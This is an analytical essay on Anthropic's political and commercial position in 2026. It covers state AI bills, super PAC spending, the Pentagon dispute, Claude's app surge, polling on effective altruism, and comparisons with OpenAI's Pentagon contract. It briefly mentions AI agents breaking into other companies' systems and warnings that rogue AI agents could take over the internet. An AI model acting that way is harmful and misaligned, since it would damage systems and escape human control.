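Anthropic won its first big legislative fight of the Trump years. In June 2025 Amodei wrote that the proposed federal ban on state AI laws was "too blunt", and the next month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Anthropic can't take much credit for such a lopsided vote. But its position is also hard to present as a fringe belief of effective altruists, since almost every Republican senator voted the same way.

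Anthropic had mixed results in California. In 2024 it tentatively supported an amended version of Senate Bill 1047, which would have set the first state rules for the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. Amodei later answered Sacks's charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that Anthropic hadn't supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. 404 Media thought this was the more substantive part of his reply. It's a good point, because a company that wanted to use regulation to crush startups would have fought the exemption.

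These efforts also made Anthropic a powerful enemy. In August 2025, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. (Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate with them.) Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, believes the network was a direct response to Anthropic's work on state bills. Without that work, he said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

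Kovacevich is an observer, not one of the founders, and investors with billions at stake might have organized anyway. If he is right, Anthropic's backing helped state bills in the short run but also gave the bills' opponents a reason to raise more than $100 million. That political harm would come from its lobbying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the super PACs' supporters also call AI safety advocates "doomers" and say these advocates promote rules that would favor Anthropic. Anthropic responds that it wants more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

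The administration has continued its own campaign against state AI laws. Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He stayed defiant, attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign, and won election to the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His example suggests that support for AI safety isn't limited to Democrats or effective altruists.

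Rogelberg writes that a slow Congress favors Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favors Anthropic. The first claim seems backwards, because Leading the Future needs Congress to pass a law that overrides the states, and the patchwork grows as long as Congress does nothing. By November 2026 the network was still campaigning for its national rulebook, so Anthropic was ahead on this issue, at least by default.

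### Chip exports

Anthropic did not get the strict limits it wants on selling advanced AI chips to China. Export controls were on the agenda when Amodei visited Washington in December 2025, but that same month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

It's hard to see how effective altruism could have mattered much here. Nvidia stood to make billions from the sales, its chief executive had lobbied Trump in person, and the government was getting a cut. Plenty of people in Congress with no connection to it wanted to keep the controls and lost too. Anthropic might have argued its case better if Amodei had been on good terms with Trump, but he would still have been asking Trump to turn down money.

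### Testing, audits and the Accord

Anthropic came closest to getting its way on testing and audits, in the same month that Trump's officials were attacking effective altruism. On September 29, two days after the dinner, Anthropic and its rivals signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On December 3, Reuters reported the White House's deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

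In mid-September, Trump was still saying that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He later changed his mind, or at least his policy, but Anthropic can claim only part of the credit. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also called for a slowdown, and a series of break-ins by AI agents at other companies' systems had made the industry look careless. The commitments are also voluntary, which makes them weaker than the laws Anthropic has campaigned for.

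Still, Anthropic signed on the same terms as everyone else. Officials who thought its links to EA disqualified it from helping to write AI policy could have left it out, and they already had a memo to justify excluding it.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic listed the White House's framework for reviewing models before release among its regulatory risks in its October filing. Anthropic may want audits in general but worry about who will run them.

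Anthropic's work on cryptography has brought it closer to the national security agencies again. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies announced new restrictions on access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

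So part of the Pentagon is dealing with Anthropic on a very sensitive matter while the Pentagon as a whole excludes its products. The government would have had to deal with whoever found the weaknesses, so this doesn't necessarily show goodwill. But as with Mythos in April, officials talk to Anthropic when its models can do something that matters to national security, whatever they think of its founders.

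### Campaign money

Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026 (Political Wire, 2026, quoting The New York Times). By the end of the campaign it had given $40 million. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

Leading the Future started with much more money. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's office website. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, together more than Anthropic contributed. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few rich individuals gave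 such groups more than $180 million before the midterms.

A spokesman said that $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action could go only toward educating the public about AI policy, not toward politics. That restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. In the second quarter, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

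Much of the money went into a single congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to report dangerous incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First and other groups that favor safeguards spent a total of $19 million supporting Bores.

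Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same kind of regulation. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Lasher shares Public First's policy but has publicly rebuffed its best-known donor. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, but the RAISE Act, which it disliked, also has Lasher's support.

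Perhaps neither network made much difference. Lasher was the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was on the losing side and had a reason to look for consolation. But the super PACs' attacks clearly made Bores famous, and Leading the Future didn't celebrate his defeat.

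### Effective altruism in the advertisements

Leading the Future said in its first advertisement against Bores that he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. In another advertisement, which ran during a televised debate in June, the super PAC Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests (Fortune (2026)). The super PAC network's spokesman told journalists that Bores had been bought by Anthropic, its investors and "the Effective Altruist community".

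The strategists used the label "effective altruist" with reporters, who knew what it meant, but the quoted parts of the advertisements don't mention effective altruism. The strategists seem to have judged that voters would recognize a famous fraudster and dislike corporate money, but wouldn't know what an effective altruist was.

No one has measured whether the Bankman-Fried line changed any votes, but it probably didn't change many. AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, and voters who don't care much about AI have little reason to care who funds AI safety groups. Any damage would have fallen first on Bores. The harm to Anthropic was indirect, because politicians who watched the race might conclude that if they accept help from Anthropic's allies, they will have to answer for Bankman-Fried.

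### The November results

The table covers the Manhattan primary and five November races. Those five are all the competitive November races in which at least one of the networks spent money and which *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported as decided the morning after the election. The figures come from White and Stan, and a blank means neither reports any spending.

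| Race | Leading the Future | Groups favoring safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
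| Colorado 8th District | | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Ricketts won |

(White's figure for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million.)

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its side's candidates did slightly better than Leading the Future's in these races, but five November contests are far too few to prove anything. Republicans of every kind also did very badly that night, and most of those whom either network backed in close races lost. AI money may have hurt Graham, whose opponent made an issue of the industry and called her "Data Center Darline".

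Leading the Future also put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. White has criticized this approach of giving modest sums to near-certain winners to earn their loyalty and improve a group's own win rate. It may work better than the close races suggest, because a member of Congress who won easily can still be grateful. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. But in October even Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

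The same is probably true of Anthropic's $40 million. The money helped pay for a network that politicians have to take seriously, and Kovacevich thinks much of the point was to show them they would have support if they pushed for regulation. Anthropic also got some of the blame for flooding elections with money, as it would have without the EA label.

### Friends in Congress

Two senior Democratic senators defended Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. On February 26, Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, accused the Pentagon of trying "to bully a leading U.S. company" (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026)). The next day Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that handles defense spending, called the two usage limits "commonsense policies" and compared the administration's tactics to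 Xi Jinping's (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026)).

Neither Warner nor Coons brought up effective altruism. They were defending limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which they said most Americans support, and Coons was also defending a company's right to refuse the government's terms. They would probably have done the same for any large American company. Trump's hostility therefore earned Anthropic some goodwill from Democrats, but as a victim of Trump, and Warner used the occasion to ask for binding rules on military AI.

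That goodwill has mattered more since the midterms. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Their majorities let them investigate the administration, bargain over its spending and block its nominees. If Warner and Coons return to the same panels, they will be in line to chair them. They could make the Pentagon explain the supply chain risk designation in public, or attach conditions to its budget. Repealing the law behind the designation would be harder, because Trump could veto the repeal.

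But Democrats also have reasons to turn on Anthropic. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits some of their victories to anger about AI data centers, and Lasher supports a moratorium on building them. Anthropic was short of computing power for much of 2026, so a Democrat who agrees with it about safety testing could still harm it more by blocking data centers than critics could by attacking its ties to effective altruism. Public First also spent nearly $1 million helping Marques win the nomination to run against Shomari Figures, the Democrat who kept the Alabama seat, and Figures may hold that against Anthropic.

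Anthropic hasn't given up on Republicans. Public First runs an arm for each party, and in September Curi and Caputo described AI safety as a bipartisan concern in Congress. But the network's Republican side is weaker. Its super PAC, Defending Our Values, had less than $315,000 left at the end of June.

Trump's goodwill looks even less dependable than the Democrats'. Relations improved with the April meeting, but only for eight weeks, until the export controls. They improved again with the September dinner and have stayed better for about ten weeks so far, though in October Anthropic was still warning investors that officials might single it out.

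## Did a reputation for safety win customers and public support?

The blacklisting ended Anthropic's Pentagon business, but the dispute also brought Claude many new users and the company a good deal of sympathy. Consumers provide only about a fifth of its revenue, however, and businesses seem to have come mostly for its coding tools. The EA label had almost no effect on the wider public, because hardly any Americans know what effective altruism is.

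### The rise to first place

In early February 2026, Claude was around 42nd among free iPhone apps in the US, according to KQ2, a Missouri television station. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that it overtook ChatGPT to reach first place on Saturday, February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement. By Monday it led on all US phones, according to research firm Sensor Tower's figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up every day (9to5Google).

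Many of the people who switched to Claude that weekend were angry with OpenAI, which had announced its own Pentagon deal that Friday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday, and *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a boycott. Someone who switched may have cared about surveillance, or disliked Trump or Altman, without having any view on whether AI could kill everyone. The surge is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's defiance and its limits on how Claude could be used were popular, but weaker evidence that people wanted a chatbot from a company known for worrying about AI.

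Claude was also gaining users before the blacklisting. Anthropic had mocked OpenAI in a Super Bowl advertisement in early February and released updates that alarmed investors in software companies. The March edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by the app-tracking firm Apptopia, credits Claude's success largely to better products and campaigns to get people to install the app, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". Its best evidence is that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February, a period mostly before the public dispute.

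But Apptopia's explanation doesn't fit the last jump very well. Similarweb, another tracking firm, estimated that Claude's apps had about 4 million daily users at the start of January, 5 million at the start of February and 11.3 million on March 2, according to TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*. A football advertisement probably doesn't explain why the app reached first place three weeks later, the day after newspapers widely covered Anthropic.

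The gains lasted well beyond that weekend. The April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, and that its downloads nearly tripled to 7.4 million. Claude also had about 75% more paying US consumers by mid-May than in January, according to card data from the analysis firm Indagari reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The article also suggests that the export controls in June helped Claude with consumers, but Indagari's figures can't support that because they stop about a month before the controls began.

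### What the new users were worth

A rough calculation suggests how much revenue the surge brought in. If Claude had kept growing at its January rate of 25% a month, it would have had a little over 6 million daily users at the start of March, so about 5 million of the actual 11.3 million were extra. Most new subscribers chose the $20-a-month plan, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026). At that price, the extra users would pay Anthropic $60 million a year if one in twenty subscribed and stayed, or $240 million if one in five did.

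The one in twenty and the one in five are guesses, and some of the 5 million came because of the advertising or the new features. Still, the surge could plausibly have replaced the income from the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. It could not have made much difference to a company with annual sales of about $50 billion, because even twice the higher estimate would be less than 1% of that.

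In January, more than 80% of Anthropic's business came from companies, according to Booth's *How Anthropic’s AI business risk could become existential*. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, still put the figure at 80% in June. Consumers' share may have been shrinking by then, because total revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, much faster than the number of paying consumers.

Claude also remained much less widely used than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The research firm Emarketer expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. But Claude's subscribers spend far more per person than ChatGPT's, and their spending began to take off around the end of 2025, according to The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026). Because the heavy spending began before the dispute,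 it looks more like a result of people using Claude for work than of protest.

### Why businesses bought Claude

Businesses that ask for a "safe" AI model usually want data privacy, few embarrassing mistakes, and reliable service, rather than protection from catastrophic risks. Anthropic's caution may help with privacy and mistakes, but its disputes with the government make reliable service harder to provide, as customers found when Fable went offline for 19 days in June.

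Anthropic's lead in coding suggests that companies chose it because it was a better tool, not mainly because of its reputation for safety. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 estimates, Anthropic had 54% of business spending on coding, compared with 40% of all business spending on models, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If safety had been the main reason, Anthropic should have done at least about as well in customer service or legal work as in programming, since a careless answer to a customer can do as much harm as a bug. This evidence is indirect, because spending surveys show what companies bought but not why.

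An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's revenue growth. In February, Claude Code's sales passed $2.5 billion a year, roughly 18% of the company's total of about $14 billion. That share excludes revenue from other companies' coding products that run on Claude.

Price matters to these customers too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Many businesses switched during the summer, although Anthropic was as well known for safety as it had been in the spring.

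In March, advisers on corporate purchasing cited reputation as a reason for caution about Anthropic. Spencer Penn, whose company LightSource sells purchasing software, told Booth that boards weigh reputational and political risks as well as performance when they choose a model. He expected companies to review their use of Claude immediately and perhaps add a second supplier, but he thought the disruption would be short. None of the advisers Booth quotes says that clients were choosing Anthropic because it had stood up to Hegseth.

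A safety reputation could still have helped Anthropic win cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. It may also have helped indirectly by attracting the researchers who made the coding tools good. The available figures don't show how large either effect was. But safety is unlikely to have been the main reason sales grew about twelvefold in a year, because Anthropic had been known for safety since 2021 and sold very little for most of that time.

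### How the public saw the dispute

More Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, paid for a poll on February 25, two days before the blacklisting. ITIF (2026) reports that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% wanted to require full access for the military. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for The Economist on March 6–9, the split was 44% to 25%. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters that same week, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, though their answers partly reflect what they think of Hegseth.

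This table gives the percentage who took the companies' side.

| Poll and position | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February: companies may restrict use | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| ITIF, February: penalizing Anthropic is overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |
| YouGov, March: companies may restrict military use | 44% | 64% | 24% |

The gap between the parties was 15 to 18 points in February and 40 points in March. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" between those polls, which may have turned a question about surveillance and weapons into one about party loyalty. But different pollsters worded their questions differently, which could explain some of the change.

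Party politics hurt Anthropic's general reputation much less. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of the most visible brands in America. The partisan gap in Anthropic's score was one point. Republicans mostly disagreed with Anthropic about military contracts but apparently didn't think less of the company for it.

Public sympathy is also a poor guide to sales, because some of Anthropic's strongest supporters don't use AI much. In the YouGov poll, people who expected AI to harm society backed the companies' right to set limits by 52% to 18%, while those who expected benefits were split, with 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. Most people who had never used AI expected harm, while regular users were more likely to expect benefits. Very liberal people were also less likely to use AI regularly than very conservative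 people, at 18% compared with 28%.

### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Surveys that only ask whether people have heard of effective altruism overstate how many have. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, and 12% said they knew the term. But 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When they asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1% to 2% showed any real knowledge of it.

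In a YouGov poll, about one in five Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes a 2023 follow-up survey in which 16% claimed to have heard of it, but checks on their understanding cut that to 3% or less. The movement thus remained obscure even after the collapse of FTX. Bankman-Fried was much better known, at 20% in 2025, and Leading the Future's strategists seem to have realized this.

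Among the few people who knew what effective altruism was, 65% to 70% liked it and 20% to 28% disliked it. These percentages are rough, because 1% to 2% of the sample is only about 50 to 110 people. At the highest estimates, 2% of adults knew the movement and 28% of those disliked it, or about one adult in 180. So few people both recognize and dislike effective altruism that the association can't have driven many consumers away from Anthropic.

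Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Democrats were more favorable than Republicans, by 67% to 50%. But the description was friendly and focused on using evidence to find the best ways of doing good. A description like the one in the White House memo, which discussed shrimp and machine minds, would presumably have got a less favorable response.

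This survey predates the September 2026 attacks by more than a year, and awareness of the movement has probably risen since. If awareness had risen fivefold, to 10%, and the same share of those who had heard of the movement disliked it, its critics would still be less than 3% of adults.

The people who know about effective altruism aren't typical of the public, which is a bigger reason for caution. Awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income and education. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of it, and graduates of elite universities were more likely to than other graduates. Many investors, engineers and political staff fit this description. The label could therefore matter to the few thousand people whose decisions affect Anthropic most, even if it does no harm with the wider public.

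### Fear of AI during the September attacks

Most Americans already saw a risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, a belief that officials were blaming on effective altruists. Politico polled 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, 2026, around the time the Pentagon posted its slogan against the movement. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make up the 63% that Forlini cites. Among Trump voters, 60% gave one of these three answers and 44% wanted to pause AI development, a larger share than had heard of effective altruism on any estimate.

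The poll came too early to measure whether the attacks worked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, but "concerned" is an easier standard to meet than "moderate risk", so the two figures don't show an increase. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. The share of liberals worried about this threat rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Fear of AI is becoming more concentrated on the left, which could eventually strengthen Anthropic's partisan image even if nobody mentions effective altruism.

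Few people act on the fear, though. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If the danger doesn't change how people vote, it probably doesn't affect which chatbot they use.

Anthropic's warnings have at least kept some credibility. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought such warnings are a form of marketing, as Sacks has accused Anthropic's of being.

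## Would Anthropic have fared better without the label?

The experience of Anthropic's rivals is a rough guide to how the company would have fared in 2026 without the effective altruism label. They build similar models, and several of their leaders have issued the same warnings. Their experience suggests that Anthropic would still have lost the Pentagon's business, but that Amodei would have attracted somewhat fewer personal attacks.

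### Five developers

| Developer | EA ties | Public warnings about AI | Limits on military use | Partisan profile | Treatment by the administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reported $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017; two directors until 2023 | Altman backed slower development in September 2026 | three stated limits, in a contract for "all lawful purposes" | mixed: a Clinton veteran runs global affairs, and its president helped launch Leading the Future | Pentagon agreement; a request to limit one model |
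| Google DeepMind | some safety staff | Hassabis backed slower development and proposed an oversight body | Google left Project Maven in 2018, but dropped its pledge against AI weapons in 2025 | low | little open conflict over AI; Trump dropped the oversight body |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | few known | Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down | no public limits; signed a contract for classified networks | Musk was a leading Trump donor in 2024 | Pentagon contract; Musk can lobby Trump directly |
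| Meta | few known | Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown | opened its Llama models to US defense agencies in 2024 | has moved closer to Trump since the 2024 election | Trump phoned Zuckerberg about a planned AI regulator |
| Anthropic | founders, early funders and trustees | the most frequent and detailed | two, which it refused to give up | seen as Democratic | blacklisting and export controls, later a dinner and a shared accord |

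OpenAI's ties to effective altruism are closer than its reputation suggests. Scribner mentions the $30 million it received from the movement's largest AI funder before Anthropic existed. If ties alone produced the EA label, OpenAI would still have it to some degree. It probably lost the label because Altman beat his board so publicly in 2023 that few people now think effective altruists run the company.

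Anthropic is also at or near the extreme in every other column. It has warned more, refused more, and got on worse with Trump's party. The five companies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the label contributed. Meta has few known EA ties and good relations with Trump, who started the August call himself, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also thinks competition will make AI safe without a slowdown, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. An administration that wants speed would like him for that view alone, so Meta's good relations don't show that a company does better without the label.

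Narrower comparisons are more useful. On two occasions in 2026, a rival took nearly the same position as Anthropic at nearly the same time.

### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

According to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI began negotiating with the Pentagon on Wednesday, February 25, and signed that Friday, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The first two are essentially Anthropic's, so on paper OpenAI had more limits than Anthropic.

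But Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and mostly defines the limits by existing law. For example, it bars the models from controlling autonomous weapons on their own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause adds no requirement of its own. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. Almost all the legal opinions Mowshowitz had seen disagreed, though he thinks the wording on weapons might work as OpenAI says.

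OpenAI relied more on technology. It provides its models only through the cloud, so the military can't install them on a drone. It also controls the safety filters, and its own security-cleared engineers help oversee the work. OpenAI argues that these measures make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz replies that Claude Gov already came with filters and embedded engineers. But according to Judge Lin, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. If she is right, OpenAI's argument is stronger.

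The first version of OpenAI's contract offered weak protection against surveillance, because the government considers it legal to buy and analyze commercial data about Americans. OpenAI later conceded that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on March 2 it announced additional wording in which the Pentagon agreed not to use OpenAI's models to deliberately track or monitor Americans, including with purchased personal data. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

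Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary, explained how a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around even this. "Surveillance" has a narrow legal meaning that arguably excludes searching data the government has bought. "Tracking" implies following someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip might not count. But Carson also thought that the new wording, applied in good faith, went further than current law. (He helps to lead Public First, which Anthropic funds, so he had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI.)

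OpenAI agreed to the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic had rejected, according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026), and this is the simplest reason why the Pentagon accepted its terms. Hegseth had complained about suppliers holding a veto, and OpenAI didn't ask for one in writing. The Pentagon also needed a replacement quickly because Claude was the only language model working on its classified networks. Making a deal with OpenAI that same evening made giving up Claude look less reckless.

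Neither reason involves effective altruism. But the Pentagon seems to have been tougher on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, thinks the Pentagon and Anthropic had probably settled the wording on weapons by the end, and that they were stuck on whether the military could use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans. Days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording against tracking Americans with purchased data. OpenAI also openly kept the right to make its models refuse requests, but the D.C. Circuit later counted Claude's trained refusals among the reasons Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

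So officials apparently trusted OpenAI with things they wouldn't allow Anthropic. The EA label may have contributed to that distrust, but so may Anthropic's left-wing image and its public criticism. Amodei didn't help when, within hours of OpenAI's deal, he wrote an internal memo in which he called the deal "safety theater" and accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump". The memo soon leaked. Michael had told Amodei on March 4 that the two sides were very close, but after the leak he announced that there was no active negotiation. Amodei apologized for the memo's tone.

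The main weakness of this comparison is that OpenAI never refused the clause that Anthropic refused, so it doesn't show how the Pentagon would have treated a company that did so without the EA label. OpenAI also came after Anthropic, when the Pentagon had more reason to be flexible. Without the label, Anthropic would presumably have had the same convictions about surveillance and rejected the same wording. At most, a little more goodwill might have helped Anthropic and the Pentagon close an already small gap. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and said it opposed Anthropic's designation.

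### The September calls for a slowdown

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of four rival developers took the same position within nine hours on September 12, 2026. At 10 a.m., Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies should slow the development of AI and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m.

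At first the administration and its allies criticized the companies together. Late that night Sacks dared both OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". On Sunday Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), but didn't say who they were (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On Monday Vice President JD Vance said it felt weird that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared it to "a Trojan horse" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

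After that, the personal attacks were mostly aimed at Amodei. He was the only executive Trump mocked in his post that Monday, and both hostile documents that reached the White House later in the month were aimed at him. Nobody in the administration is known to have attacked Hassabis or Musk personally for agreeing with Amodei. Altman fared slightly worse than they did, since Sacks criticized him alongside Amodei.

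The EA label is only one of several differences that could explain this. Amodei spoke first that Saturday and had the most detailed plan, which included giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside AI companies. But OpenAI had published its own proposals days earlier, including international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), so being first can't be the whole explanation.

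Amodei's past quarrels with the administration probably matter more than the label. Curi and Caputo report that Trump's circle considers him the chief spokesperson for AI safety after those fights, and that Trump's surrogates see him as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. One source close to the administration did object to his "ideology", calling it globalist. Curi also says Amodei's poor communication with the administration had already hurt Anthropic. He would have had most of these problems even without the effective altruism label.

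Musk is a poor comparison because he was also helping to stop a regulator. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang persuaded Trump, in separate conversations, to back away from a proposed AI oversight body. Although Musk publicly supported a slowdown, his private opposition to new oversight gave Trump little reason to attack him.

The oversight body was Hassabis's idea, which makes him a better comparison. AI companies would have funded it to test the most powerful models before release, much as the brokerage industry funds its own regulator, FINRA. Huang and the others argued that it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This argument is close to Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture, and they made it without relying on effective altruism. Within the administration, Wiles and Bessent favored stronger oversight, while Sacks wanted as little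 as possible, according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026).

Hassabis lost the argument, but nobody circulated a memo about his friends and relatives. This is some evidence that Amodei would have suffered the same defeats without the label, but fewer insults. However, Hassabis works for Google, whose chief executive sat next to Trump at the September state dinner, and Google wasn't suing the Pentagon.

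Trump also objected to any slowdown, whoever proposed it. He summed up his view as "Let's go and let's win" hours before he dined with Amodei on September 27, according to Constantin (2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*).

### Would critics have found another label?

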